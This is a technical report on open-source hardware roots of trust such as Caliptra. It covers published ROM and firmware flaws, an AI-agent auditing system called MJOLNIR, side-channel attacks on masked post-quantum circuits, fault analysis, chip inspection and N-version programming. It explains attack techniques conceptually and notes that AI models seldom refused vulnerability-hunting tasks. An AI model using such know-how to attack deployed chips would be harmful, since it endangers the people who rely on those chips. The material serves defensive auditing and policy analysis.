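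Few affected chips were probably on sale when the project published the flaw, because CHIPS Alliance released the 2.1 circuit design in October 2025 and chips usually take a year or more to go from a final design to customers. But vendors that sent a design to the factory in the first half of 2026 may have the faulty ROM in products that are only now arriving. A buyer would have to ask the vendor whether a chip has the faulty ROM, because Caliptra's certificates don't include a fingerprint of the ROM.

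### Thirty-four bugs in one release

The published vulnerabilities are a small part of what the project has corrected. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, examined all 295 changes that the project merged after release 2.1.0 of its core firmware, up to 27 October 2026. They identified 34 security-relevant bugs that were already in that release:

| Type of correction | Number |
|---|---|
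| Vulnerabilities with a CVE number | 5 |
| Security bugs that maintainers fixed without a CVE number | 22 |
| Hardening, such as erasing secrets from memory after use | 7 |

"Security-relevant" here covers any code that lets an attacker's input break one of the project's security goals, and any code that lacks a defence the project requires, even if exploiting the gap would take a further attack. Some of the 34 were in features the project was still developing.

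Other flaws directly affect attestation. One command was meant to authorise a piece of the chip's firmware and record its measurement, but it recorded whatever measurement the caller supplied instead of the one Caliptra had verified. The maintainers fixed this without a CVE number. The ROM also left the chip's operating mode out of its measurements, so a verifier couldn't use them to tell whether a chip was in subsystem mode and possibly exposed to CVE-2026-11835.

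Besides the two published ROM flaws, the list includes eight other bugs that are in the ROM, according to their descriptions, and none has a CVE number. They include a failure to lock two identity keys against overwriting and another gap between checking and using the firmware's manifest. Vendors can't remove these bugs from chips built with that version of the ROM, and those that only follow published advisories wouldn't know about them.

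### How MJOLNIR searches for bugs

MacDonald and colleagues compiled the list to test MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in roots of trust. General-purpose tools tend to look for crashes, which works badly here because a chip doesn't crash when it accepts a command from the wrong caller.

MJOLNIR first gives its agents summaries of the project's threats and design. One agent then examines each source file, another merges duplicate findings, and a sceptical reviewer tries to reject each remaining finding. For findings that survive, an agent writes a test that demonstrates the bug using the project's own testing tools. This agent may not change the code under examination. The reviewer then looks at the test and its result.

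The results on the 34 known bugs depended heavily on the AI model. MJOLNIR found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The best simple agent, without the additional stages, found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Argon found all five bugs that have CVE numbers. Flash also spotted CVE-2026-11835, but its reviewer wrongly dismissed the finding at the last stage. A single scan that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that code is sound.

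The researchers also looked for unreported bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings across three open-source projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, which Google's Chromebooks use, and OpenPRoT is firmware for components that check the rest of a server.

| Code | Confirmed findings | Number of scans | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 37 | 9, with three AI models | $7.62 to $180.03 |
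| Caliptra control unit: ROM and message protocols | 9 | 1 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment | 0 | 1 | $39.36 |
| OpenTitan firmware | 3 | 1 | $47.34 |
| OpenTitan RTL | 5 | 1 | $146.16 |
| OpenPRoT | 10 | 1 | $60.46 |

Caliptra accounts for 46 of the 64. It also received 11 of the 14 scans in the table, so the higher count doesn't mean that its code is worse than OpenTitan's.

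Searching for flaws took little time or money, not counting the maintainers' time. The 2023 audit by Kisliakov and colleagues took 30 person-days. A scan of the runtime firmware took between six minutes and about two hours. More expensive scans didn't reliably report more issues. A scan with Argon cost $31.16 on average and reported about 23 issues, while one with Flash cost $180.03 and reported eight. Flash has a lower price per unit of text, but it processed more than five times as much.

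### How far to trust the count

MacDonald and colleagues counted a bug once for each scan that found it, so the total of 64 includes duplicates. For example, the 24 confirmed findings from the first three Flash scans came from about 16 places in the code. The total also leaves out some bugs, because maintainers checked only a random sample of 12 of the 68 issues that the three Argon scans reported. They confirmed 10 of the 12, so many of the other 56 are probably real too.

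The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a bug. Two or more of them assessed each of 56 findings on the runtime firmware, and they agreed on only 51%, no better than chance. The sample included findings from the simpler agents and from reduced versions of MJOLNIR. One maintainer considered whether an attacker could exploit the problem by itself, while another also counted missing defences. The researchers settled the 26 disputes by checking the code themselves and judged 20 to be real bugs. MJOLNIR's precision with Flash stayed at 100% when they left out the disputed cases, so the disagreement casts more doubt on how serious the findings are than on whether they describe the code correctly.

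The researchers have ties to Caliptra. One is affiliated with the project, four did the work while at Google, which co-founded it, and CHIPS Alliance hosts their tool, MJOLNIR. They had a reason to make MJOLNIR look effective, but no obvious reason to make Caliptra look bad. They have withheld details of the 64 new findings until the projects fix the flaws, so nobody else can check the findings yet.

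The repeated scans give a rough idea of how much remains. In five scans of the runtime firmware with Flash, MJOLNIR reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum:

missed ≥ (m − 1)/m × a² / 2b

Here m is the number of surveys, a is the number of species seen in only one, and b is the number seen in exactly two. With m = 5, a = 16 and b = 5, the result is about 20, so Flash alone would probably report at least 20 more issues if run enough times. The estimate is crude because the researchers matched issues by their position in the code, but it suggests that the scans missed much of what one inexpensive model could find.

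### Weak code, or code that people can inspect

These numbers can support opposite conclusions about Caliptra.

A critic could call the code weak. The 34 known bugs amount to about one for every 1,100 lines of core firmware, and the project found them within months of the release. In 2023, Microsoft specifically asked NCC Group to make sure that nobody could bypass the firmware loading process, but a later ROM had a bypass.

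The circuit design may have problems too. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells an automated tool for checking RTL, announced in May that it had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority problems in Caliptra's 300,000 lines of code. It described only one type of problem, which could make it easier for a fault to push a circuit into a protected state. The figures deserve little weight for now because they could help sell the tool and no independent confirmation has appeared. But any real problems would be as permanent in finished chips as a ROM flaw.

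A supporter could reply that Caliptra has a long list of bugs because people can look for them. Microsoft describes "transparency builds trust" as one of the project's founding principles, and the list is a result of that transparency. Closed products have no comparable count. If a closed vendor corrected 22 security bugs without an advisory, customers would see only a new version number. Infineon's timing leak went unnoticed for 14 years, and Intel never announced that its TPM had been setting 32 bits of every nonce to a fixed value.

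The number of bugs found in Caliptra doesn't show whether it is more or less safe than closed products. The number found in any product depends on how many bugs exist and how hard people look for them, and outsiders know neither for closed products. Publishing a bug immediately improves the evidence about a chip, but it improves the chip's protection only if the chip receives the fix.

The record does support the narrower criticism that version 2.1 was not mature enough to put permanently into silicon when the project released it. A vendor that waited six months before finalizing its ROM would have avoided several flaws, with little disadvantage beyond the delay.

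### Cheap auditing for both sides

Continual code scanning is now practical for maintainers. Three root-of-trust projects have used MJOLNIR on more than 800 proposed changes in four months, which lets them catch mistakes before release. An early prototype also found CVE-2026-7328.

MJOLNIR and the firmware release that the researchers scanned are both public, so attackers can repeat the search for the price of a meal. Withholding the details of the new findings therefore gives limited protection. The AI models' restrictions are unlikely to stop attackers. The models refused only 11 tasks across 34 scans, though they often refused when asked to invent new vulnerabilities.

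Maintainers have a fair chance of finding flaws in replaceable firmware before attackers do, because they can scan it before release, they know the design, and each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to exploit. For the ROM and the circuit, the attacker's chances improve with time. A server chip may stay in use for five years or more with the same ROM, while AI models keep improving. Moving from Flash to Argon raised the number of known bugs found in the same code from 10 to 17. Whoever examines ROM 2.1.0 in 2029 will probably find flaws that nobody can find today.

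A vendor with closed code could run the same kind of scan privately and never give attackers the source. This is a good argument for secrecy if the vendor is diligent and its code doesn't leak. But outsiders can't tell whether a vendor has run such a scan or what it found, and a state may be able to steal the source or extract the firmware from a chip. Open code is still better for a regulator that wants evidence as well as protection, though it makes it more important to keep the ROM small and scan it heavily before manufacture.

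### From one correction to many chips

A firmware flaw in Caliptra is easier to fix than one in the TPM reference code. Caliptra's maintainers fix it once, and every integrator that follows the rules can use the fix unchanged, whereas each TPM vendor has to fix its own version.

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7328* explains that integrators must rebuild the firmware with the fix and sign it again before installing it. Owners with their own keys in the chip must sign it too. A chip maker that buys Caliptra inside a larger block from a supplier such as Rambus may have to wait for that supplier. As with TPMs, a slow vendor can leave its customers exposed long after a fix exists.

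A flaw found in both Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1 has to be corrected twice, because CHIPS Alliance maintains a separate branch for each version, and firmware from one isn't listed as compatible with the other's ROM. That is still far fewer corrections than the 2025 TPM flaw needed.

Chips can use a security version number to refuse old firmware. The project raises this number when a security problem is serious enough, but its release page lists it as 0 for all 2.0 and 2.1 firmware. If a corrected release has the same number as the flawed one, the chip will accept either. A verifier can still tell the two releases apart by their fingerprints if it keeps an up-to-date list of them.

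Public databases aren't a reliable source for such a list. For CVE-2026-5818, OSV's text lists firmware 2.0.1 as affected, but its machine-readable data lists it as fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) marks ROM 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed, whereas NVD includes it in the affected range. An automatic check could therefore approve a chip with an unrepairable flaw. The Caliptra project can settle such a contradiction once for every vendor, whereas for TPMs a regulator would have to ask each vendor about its own products.

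## Where identical RTL still gives unequal chips

A chip built with a correct Caliptra release can still have weak security, because the RTL does not determine how much power the circuit draws, how long its wires are or what else is connected to it.

### From source code to silicon

Every integrator takes the common RTL through the same steps, usually with its own tools, factory and suppliers:

| Step | What happens | What can differ between vendors |
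|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections | Which gates the software picks, and whether it keeps logic that looks redundant |
| Layout | Software places the gates and routes the wires | Signal delays, and which wires run side by side |
| Manufacturing process | A factory makes the chip | Transistor size, operating voltage and the behaviour of the random noise source |
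| Packaging | A supplier mounts and encloses the chip | How close an attacker can bring a probe |
| Power supply | Engineers design the regulators and filters | How clearly power use is visible from outside, and how easily a voltage drop reaches the circuit |
| Fuse programming | The vendor writes keys and settings into the chip | How secret the keys stay, and which protections are on |

Even a vendor that follows the "as-is" rule has to change some files. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists seven basic components, such as an XOR gate, that each vendor must replace with equivalents from its own factory's library. Vendors also have to supply ten memory blocks for Adams Bridge, Caliptra's post-quantum cryptography circuit, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*.

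Synthesis is especially risky for security features because it can remove the redundant logic that Caliptra uses to resist faults. Synthesis software is designed to make circuits small, so it may delete a second copy of a calculation. Vendors therefore have to give the software a list of components that it may resize but not remove. If a vendor forgets, the chip still passes its functional tests but loses some of its protection.

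### How masking works, and how software can undo it

A chip uses a little extra power whenever a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. Someone who measures this many times can work out secrets from it. Masking is the main defence. The circuit splits each secret bit x into two shares, x₀ and x₁, so that

x = x₀ ⊕ x₁

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The circuit picks x₁ at random each time. If x is 1, the shares are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. If x is 0, they are both 0 or both 1. Either share is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so measuring one share reveals nothing.

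The circuit then has to calculate with the shares without ever bringing them together. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, a conference talk, gives a standard way to calculate a AND b (written a ∧ b), with r as a fresh random bit:

c₀ = (a₀ ∧ b₀) ⊕ r ⊕ (a₀ ∧ b₁)

c₁ = (a₁ ∧ b₀) ⊕ r ⊕ (a₁ ∧ b₁)

The two results are shares of a ∧ b, because r cancels out when they are combined. The order matters: the circuit has to add r before the last term. But synthesis software may notice that a₀ appears twice in the first line and rewrite it as

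c₀ = r ⊕ (a₀ ∧ (b₀ ⊕ b₁))

This always gives the same answer and needs one fewer gate. However, b₀ ⊕ b₁ equals b, so the secret is now on a wire. Vendors normally run an equivalence check between the netlist and the RTL, but the rewritten line would pass it. Designers prevent such rewriting by putting registers between the steps or marking the gates as not to be changed.

Layout can weaken masking even if the netlist is correct. Signals on wires of different lengths arrive at slightly different times, so a gate may briefly combine values that should stay apart. Neighbouring wires can also affect each other electrically. Security proofs for masking usually assume that each share leaks independently, but researchers have found real devices where this isn't true.

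The benefit of masking also depends on how noisy the measurements are. As a rule of thumb, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with

σ²ᵈ

where σ is the size of the noise and d is the number of shares. Suppose that two vendors use the same RTL and one vendor's chip has twice as much noise. Without masking (d = 1), an attacker needs about four times as many measurements on the noisier chip. With two shares, the attacker needs about 16 times as many. Masking therefore makes the differences between vendors' chips larger, although it makes all of them harder to attack.

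### Published tests of Adams Bridge

Adams Bridge handles ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, and in newer versions also ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys. Researchers have tested it several times, but on different versions and with different methods:

| Test | Version | Device | Power traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh | Late 2024, unmasked | FPGA | 10,000 | Recovered parts of the signing key |
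| Saarinen | May 2025, partly masked | Simulation | 11,000 | Strong leakage, no key recovered |
| Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut | 2025, partly masked | FPGA | 1,000,000 | No leakage detected in the masked operations |
| Iskander and Kirah | Partly masked | Simulation | 20,000 | Leakage detected, no key recovered |

A trace is a recording of power use during one operation. An FPGA is a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure, so they can try out a design before manufacturing it.

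Karabulut and Azarderakhsh's *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* describes an attack on a step in which the chip multiplies numbers in the secret key by public numbers that change with each signature. An attacker can try all 8.4 million possible values of one secret number, predict how many bits in a register would change during each signature for each value, and see which value's predictions best match the measured power.

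Caliptra sets the registers to zero after each operation so that no secrets remain in them, but this made the attack easier. The attacker knows what a register contained beforehand and has to guess only the new value. CHIPS Alliance still requires firmware to clear the registers, which is sensible, but clearing them makes masking more important.

The abstract says an attacker can extract Caliptra's "secret keys", but the body of the paper reports recovering only some of the numbers in a key. An attacker could presumably recover the rest the same way. They would also need thousands of different messages signed with the same key. A thief would have difficulty getting these, but an operator trying to cheat a regulator might only have to request thousands of attestation reports, if the chip signs them with ML-DSA.

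The version that Merve Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked had no masking, and its documentation didn't claim any resistance to side channels. The project later masked part of the circuit. *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, a set of 2025 Microsoft slides by Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut (a different Karabulut), shows that the circuit masks the multiplication that the attack exploited and the first stage of the inverse transform that follows. In later stages it only shuffles the order of operations. The slides give the area overhead of masking as six times, which explains why the designers didn't mask everything.

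Microsoft tested the result with TVLA, a common statistical method that compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. If the two groups differ by a score of more than 4.5, power use depends on the data. Microsoft's scores stayed below 4.5 after a million traces. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim for "critical datapaths".

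Saarinen simulated the circuit and counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle. The highest score, 185.5, came from unpacking the secret key, a step that isn't masked. Microsoft's graphs cover only the multiplication and the inverse transform, so the two results are compatible. But Saarinen also found scores of 54 to 81 in the masked parts and suspected bugs there. One of these leaks was in a circuit that converts between two kinds of masking. According to Microsoft's slides, version 2.1 removed such conversions to save space and time, so that leak may be gone.

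Saarinen cautions that the circuit processes many bits at once, which makes it difficult to isolate any one of them, and that a high score doesn't show that an attacker could recover a key. He also found that the documentation left out a check that firmware must make when it uses Adams Bridge to verify signatures. Caliptra's security team replied in May 2025 that it would document the check, which the project had added to its firmware in March.

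*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) examines the stages that Adams Bridge only shuffles. Adams Bridge picks a random starting point among 64 operations and then continues in sequence, which gives 64 possible orders, compared with about 2²⁹⁶ for a complete shuffle. The paper also reports that the masked stage fails TVLA with a score of 13.18. That result deserves less weight because the measurement also includes an unmasked stage and because earlier versions of the paper reported a pass. The current version begins with several pages of corrections.

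The results of these tests can't simply be combined. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) notes that the 2.1 release added ML-KEM and uses different arithmetic for each method, so a result for the older circuit may not apply to the newer one. On this evidence, masking probably stops the 2024 attack, but the secret key is still exposed in other steps, although none of the later analyses recovered a key.

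All four tests also used an FPGA or a simulation. An FPGA builds each gate from general-purpose parts, and its wiring and power use differ from those of a finished chip. Microsoft ran its FPGA at 10 MHz, whereas its designers report 600 MHz for a modern manufacturing process. A slow clock makes measurement easier, so a pass on the FPGA is encouraging, but it can't rule out a leak that a particular vendor's synthesis or layout introduces later.

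### Looking for faults before manufacture

Vendors can check the netlist for some of these problems while they can still correct them. In *SYNFI*, Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022) developed a tool for this and tried it on OpenTitan, the open-source security chip. Most of them worked at Google or at lowRISC, which maintains OpenTitan.

To use SYNFI, an engineer chooses part of the netlist and specifies how many faults may happen at once. SYNFI makes two copies of that part and changes gates in one of them, for example by turning a NAND gate into an AND gate. It then converts both copies into a logical formula, and a solver searches for any fault that changes the output without setting off an alarm. Unlike a laboratory test, this method can cover every gate in the selected part.

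The results for OpenTitan were mixed:

- In the AES encryption block, which had no fault protection at the time, a single fault in the round counter or in certain control signals could break the encryption. Nasahl and colleagues added protection, checked it with SYNFI and contributed it to the project.
- The life-cycle controller, which decides whether the chip is in production or debugging mode, resisted the faults they tried. They found no way to switch a production chip into the debugging mode for returned products.
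- The processor runs two copies of its core and compares them. This detected faults in the program counter, which records the next instruction.

Nasahl and colleagues also confirmed that synthesis had not removed the protections they examined. But they tested only netlists from OpenTitan's own tools and from open-source ones, and another vendor's tools could produce a different netlist from the same RTL.

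SYNFI can't show how easy it is to cause a fault in a finished chip, because it doesn't model the power supply, the package or the distance between gates. A voltage drop may also disturb hundreds of gates at once, while SYNFI analyzes only as many as the engineer specifies. Only a physical test can measure how often an attack like the one on AMD's boot check would succeed.

Researchers have begun to check Caliptra's masking before manufacture too. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) examines one Adams Bridge component with 5,543 cells (basic logic elements). A quick scan flagged 363 wires where masking might fail. Further analysis proved 198 of them safe and left 165 for a person to review, many of which may be false alarms.

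Both methods would be more useful to a regulator if each integrator ran them on its own final netlist and published the results. SYNFI accepts netlists from commercial tools without changes, so secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty.

### A correct block with the wrong connections

A vendor can also leave Caliptra's RTL unchanged but connect it badly to the rest of the chip. For example, one of Caliptra's 2026 ROM flaws is dangerous only in chips where another processor can write to unprotected memory that Caliptra reads.

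Random numbers are another weak point. An attacker who can predict one share of a masked secret can recover the secret from the other share. Caliptra can use its own random-number generator, fed by a noise source from the vendor, or take numbers from elsewhere in the chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that the second option can't give the same security, particularly against faults during boot. Vendors that use Caliptra's generator should still measure the noise source on finished silicon to set its self-tests correctly. Tests that are too strict may stall the chip during boot, and tests that are too lenient may let it accept poor random numbers.

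The integration specification contains roughly 70 requirements for vendors. For about two-thirds of them, the required evidence is a "statement of conformance", the vendor's own assurance that it complied. Only five require a test on the finished silicon, and all five concern fuses.

The first concerns the key that Caliptra uses at power-on to decrypt the chip's unique secret. Vendors must keep the registers that hold this key out of the scan chain, which connects a chip's registers in series so that engineers can shift out their contents to check for manufacturing defects. If a vendor includes the key by mistake, someone with access to the test interface might read it. Caliptra is supposed to erase its secrets before a scan, but this works only if the rest of the chip signals it 5,000 clock cycles in advance, which is another requirement.

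Unless each chip generates its own decryption key from tiny physical variations, the vendor builds one key into the circuit just before manufacture, and every chip made from that layout has the same key. An attacker who reads the key from one chip then needs only the encrypted secret from another chip's fuses to calculate that chip's identity and forge its reports.

The second requirement is that the chip signal Caliptra when someone opens its debugging interface, so that Caliptra erases its secrets and derives different keys. If a vendor connects this signal incorrectly, Caliptra continues to treat the chip as a normal production device. Once Caliptra has recorded the measurement of the program that counts computations, an operator could attach a debugger and change that program, and the chip's reports would still look normal.

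Neither mistake changes Caliptra's RTL or firmware. A reviewer who examined only the public source would miss both, however thorough the review.

### Checking a finished chip against the source

A regulator may also want to confirm that a vendor really used the published RTL, which attestation can't show.

Measuring timing is an easy first check. In Saarinen's tests, Adams Bridge took 18,770 clock cycles to verify a signature and 15,530 to generate a key. A chip with very different timings probably contains a different version or a different circuit. Matching timings are weak evidence that the circuit is the same, because someone who adds a back door has good reason to leave the timing unchanged.

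Imaging gives more information. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector can photograph some chips from the back without destroying them. The light's wavelength, about one micrometre, limits the resolution. The average cell in Adams Bridge is only about 0.27 micrometres across, based on CHIPS Alliance's figure of 0.086 square millimetres for the logic in a 5-nanometre process and Iskander and Kirah's count of about 1.17 million cells. An inspector could find the memory blocks and check the circuit's approximate size, but could not reliably make out individual gates.

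To see every gate, a laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip and is slow and expensive for advanced processes. Even then, some changes to the transistors are hard to see. The images show a layout, not RTL, so the laboratory needs the vendor's layout files for comparison. Without them, it would have to reconstruct the netlist from millions of gates and prove that it matches the RTL.

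Destroying one chip can still reveal a lot about others, because all chips from the same set of photomasks (the patterns that a factory uses to print circuits) have the same layout. But a vendor could make a second set of masks and give the inspector only the honest chips. The inspector should therefore choose chips at random from those in use. If a fraction f of the fleet is different, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

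1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching a change in 10% of the chips, an inspector has to examine 29 of them, or 299 if the change is in only 1%. This is practical with a quick, non-destructive test, but hardly with one that takes weeks per chip and destroys expensive accelerators. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch a single incorrectly programmed chip, whose fuses can differ from those of every other chip in the fleet.

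The most practical check probably starts before manufacture. An inspector with access to the vendor's files could confirm that the netlist matches the published RTL, that the protections are still there and that the layout matches the netlist. Destructive inspection of a few randomly chosen chips could then confirm that the factory used that layout. But the vendor would have to show an outsider its most valuable files, and a treaty partner might never get that access, even for a chip whose root of trust is open source.

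### Which evidence carries over

A proof that Caliptra's RTL calculates signatures correctly applies to every chip whose netlist passes an equivalence check. A firmware review likewise applies to every chip that runs the reviewed version. Operations designed to take a fixed number of clock cycles also take the same number on every chip, because the RTL sets it.

Evidence about masking and fault protection carries over only partly from the shared RTL to a vendor's chip. A passing result on the RTL shows that the design can be secure, but each vendor has to repeat the analysis on its own netlist and then measure the finished chip. Vendors also have to test their noise source, fuses, debugging signals and memory connections, which the shared RTL does not include. They must repeat the physical tests if they change the manufacturing process or revise the layout.

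Sharing a design reduces some of this work. A laboratory that has already attacked one Caliptra chip knows where the secrets are and when to measure, but it still has to test the second vendor's physical chip. Saarinen cites one certification scheme that allows 35 person-days to analyse a root of trust for vulnerabilities. At that rate, five vendors would need 175 person-days, less whatever the laboratory saves by reusing its methods. FIPS certificates can't replace this testing for now. Saarinen points out that current FIPS tests of post-quantum modules mainly check whether the outputs are correct, so a chip with broken masking would pass.

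## How separate and shared flaws affect a fleet of chips

Every vendor adds some flaws of its own to whatever it takes from a common source, so a fleet of chips from several vendors will usually have both. People who want vendors to keep their designs separate typically reason like this:

1. Engineers who work separately make different mistakes.
2. A flaw in one vendor's chips is therefore usually absent from the others.
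3. Someone who exploits the flaw can forge only that vendor's reports.
4. The other vendors' reports remain sound, so a rule that depends on chip reports can keep working.

This argument fails if vendors copy code, as some TPM makers did, or if a rule fails once any one vendor's reports can be forged. Even when vendors copy nothing, the argument assumes that separate engineers make different mistakes, which software researchers have tested directly.

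### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs all of them and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system used a simpler arrangement, running two programs and disconnecting if they disagreed. These methods protect against mistakes only if the versions rarely fail at the same time.

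In their 1986 study *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this on 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

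The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But the failures clustered:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and an Irvine program failed all of the same ones. The Irvine program failed fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests overall, so chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

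Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier project had already found and removed its ambiguities. Intel and STMicroelectronics made a similar common mistake when both skipped leading zeros to save time.

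Separate versions still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

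### Why the same inputs defeat different teams

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how teams with no contact can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs might receive gives

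P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because a failure by one suggests that the input is hard.

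The variance can easily be larger than the other term. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Nearly all of the 0.37% comes from two rare inputs, one that 60% of programs get wrong and one that 70% get wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. With one plausible spread of difficulty, five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five. They had to assume the spread because nobody had measured it.

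For chips, the "inputs" include methods of attack. Many vendors find it hard to defend against precise timing, voltage drops and commands of unexpected length, so a new technique that breaks one product may well break others.

Chips are also worse off than the programs in the experiment because an attacker chooses the input and can choose a different one for each vendor. Two vendors' chips can therefore both be forgeable without failing on the same input. An attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it deliberately, even if it appears in only one random test in a million. By that standard, 21 of the 27 programs were breakable.

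A customer can try to reduce shared mistakes by making the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages. Littlewood and colleagues call this forced diversity. If the inputs that are hard with one method are easy with the other, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Combining discrete and firmware TPMs has a little of this effect, because they are vulnerable to different physical attacks. Buying firmware TPMs from two vendors gives less of this protection than combining the two types.

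### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that students had written the programs as coursework, without a prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though that experiment may have used unusually difficult tests. They also noted that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. That was only one person, so it did not settle whether professionals would make fewer of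 the same mistakes as each other. In a mailing-list post, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) makes a similar objection and compares such studies with psychologists' reliance on American undergraduates.

The critics also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, whereas the one for a later UCLA experiment was 64. The UCLA programmers produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. More importantly, UCLA had counted identical faults but had not measured how often programs failed together, and faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input.

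The best reply to the critics was a second experiment, in which NASA and four universities produced 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the results again ruled out the possibility that the programs failed independently.

Both experiments used small programs and neither involved attackers, so their figures can't be applied to chips. But their results make it unreasonable to assume that separate vendors' chips fail independently. AI-written code may weaken that assumption further. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program now that language models make it cheap. If competing vendors write their firmware with the same model, they may make more of the same mistakes.

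### One design with everyone's reviewers

The argument for a shared design is that five vendors can check one design much more thoroughly than each could check its own. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports the computer scientist Lui Sha's argument that spending a fixed budget on one reliable version is almost always better than splitting it across three.

A shared design is attractive because vendors can pool their reviews. Suppose that any new design has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, that there is money for five reviews, and that each review has a 50% chance of catching the flaw. If five vendors each review their own design once, each design has a 15% chance of keeping a serious flaw. If they use all five reviews on one shared design, that chance falls to 0.9% (30% × 0.5⁵).

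However, this assumes that reviewers miss different flaws, and the objection to assuming that programmers make different mistakes applies here too. Suppose instead that half of all flaws are easy to find, so a review catches them 90% of the time, and half are hard to find, so a review catches them 10% of the time. A single review still catches half of all flaws on average. But after five reviews, the shared design has a 9% chance of a flaw, ten times the earlier figure, because the hard flaws mostly survive.

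Evidence from root-of-trust reviews is mixed on whether additional reviews find more flaws. Repeated AI scans of Caliptra kept finding new issues, so additional reviews were worthwhile. But Infineon's timing leak went undetected through about 80 certification evaluations. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

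A common design also lets engineers talk to each other more freely. Boeing used different processors in its 777 airliner but, according to Littlewood and colleagues, decided against separately written software because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise contain.

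Sha's argument has opponents. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* concludes that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. But this applies to versions that run in parallel, where one can make up for another's mistake. An AI accelerator normally has one root of trust, and another vendor's sound design doesn't protect it. Diversity across a fleet therefore limits how many chips fail together without making any one chip safer.

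### The monoculture objection

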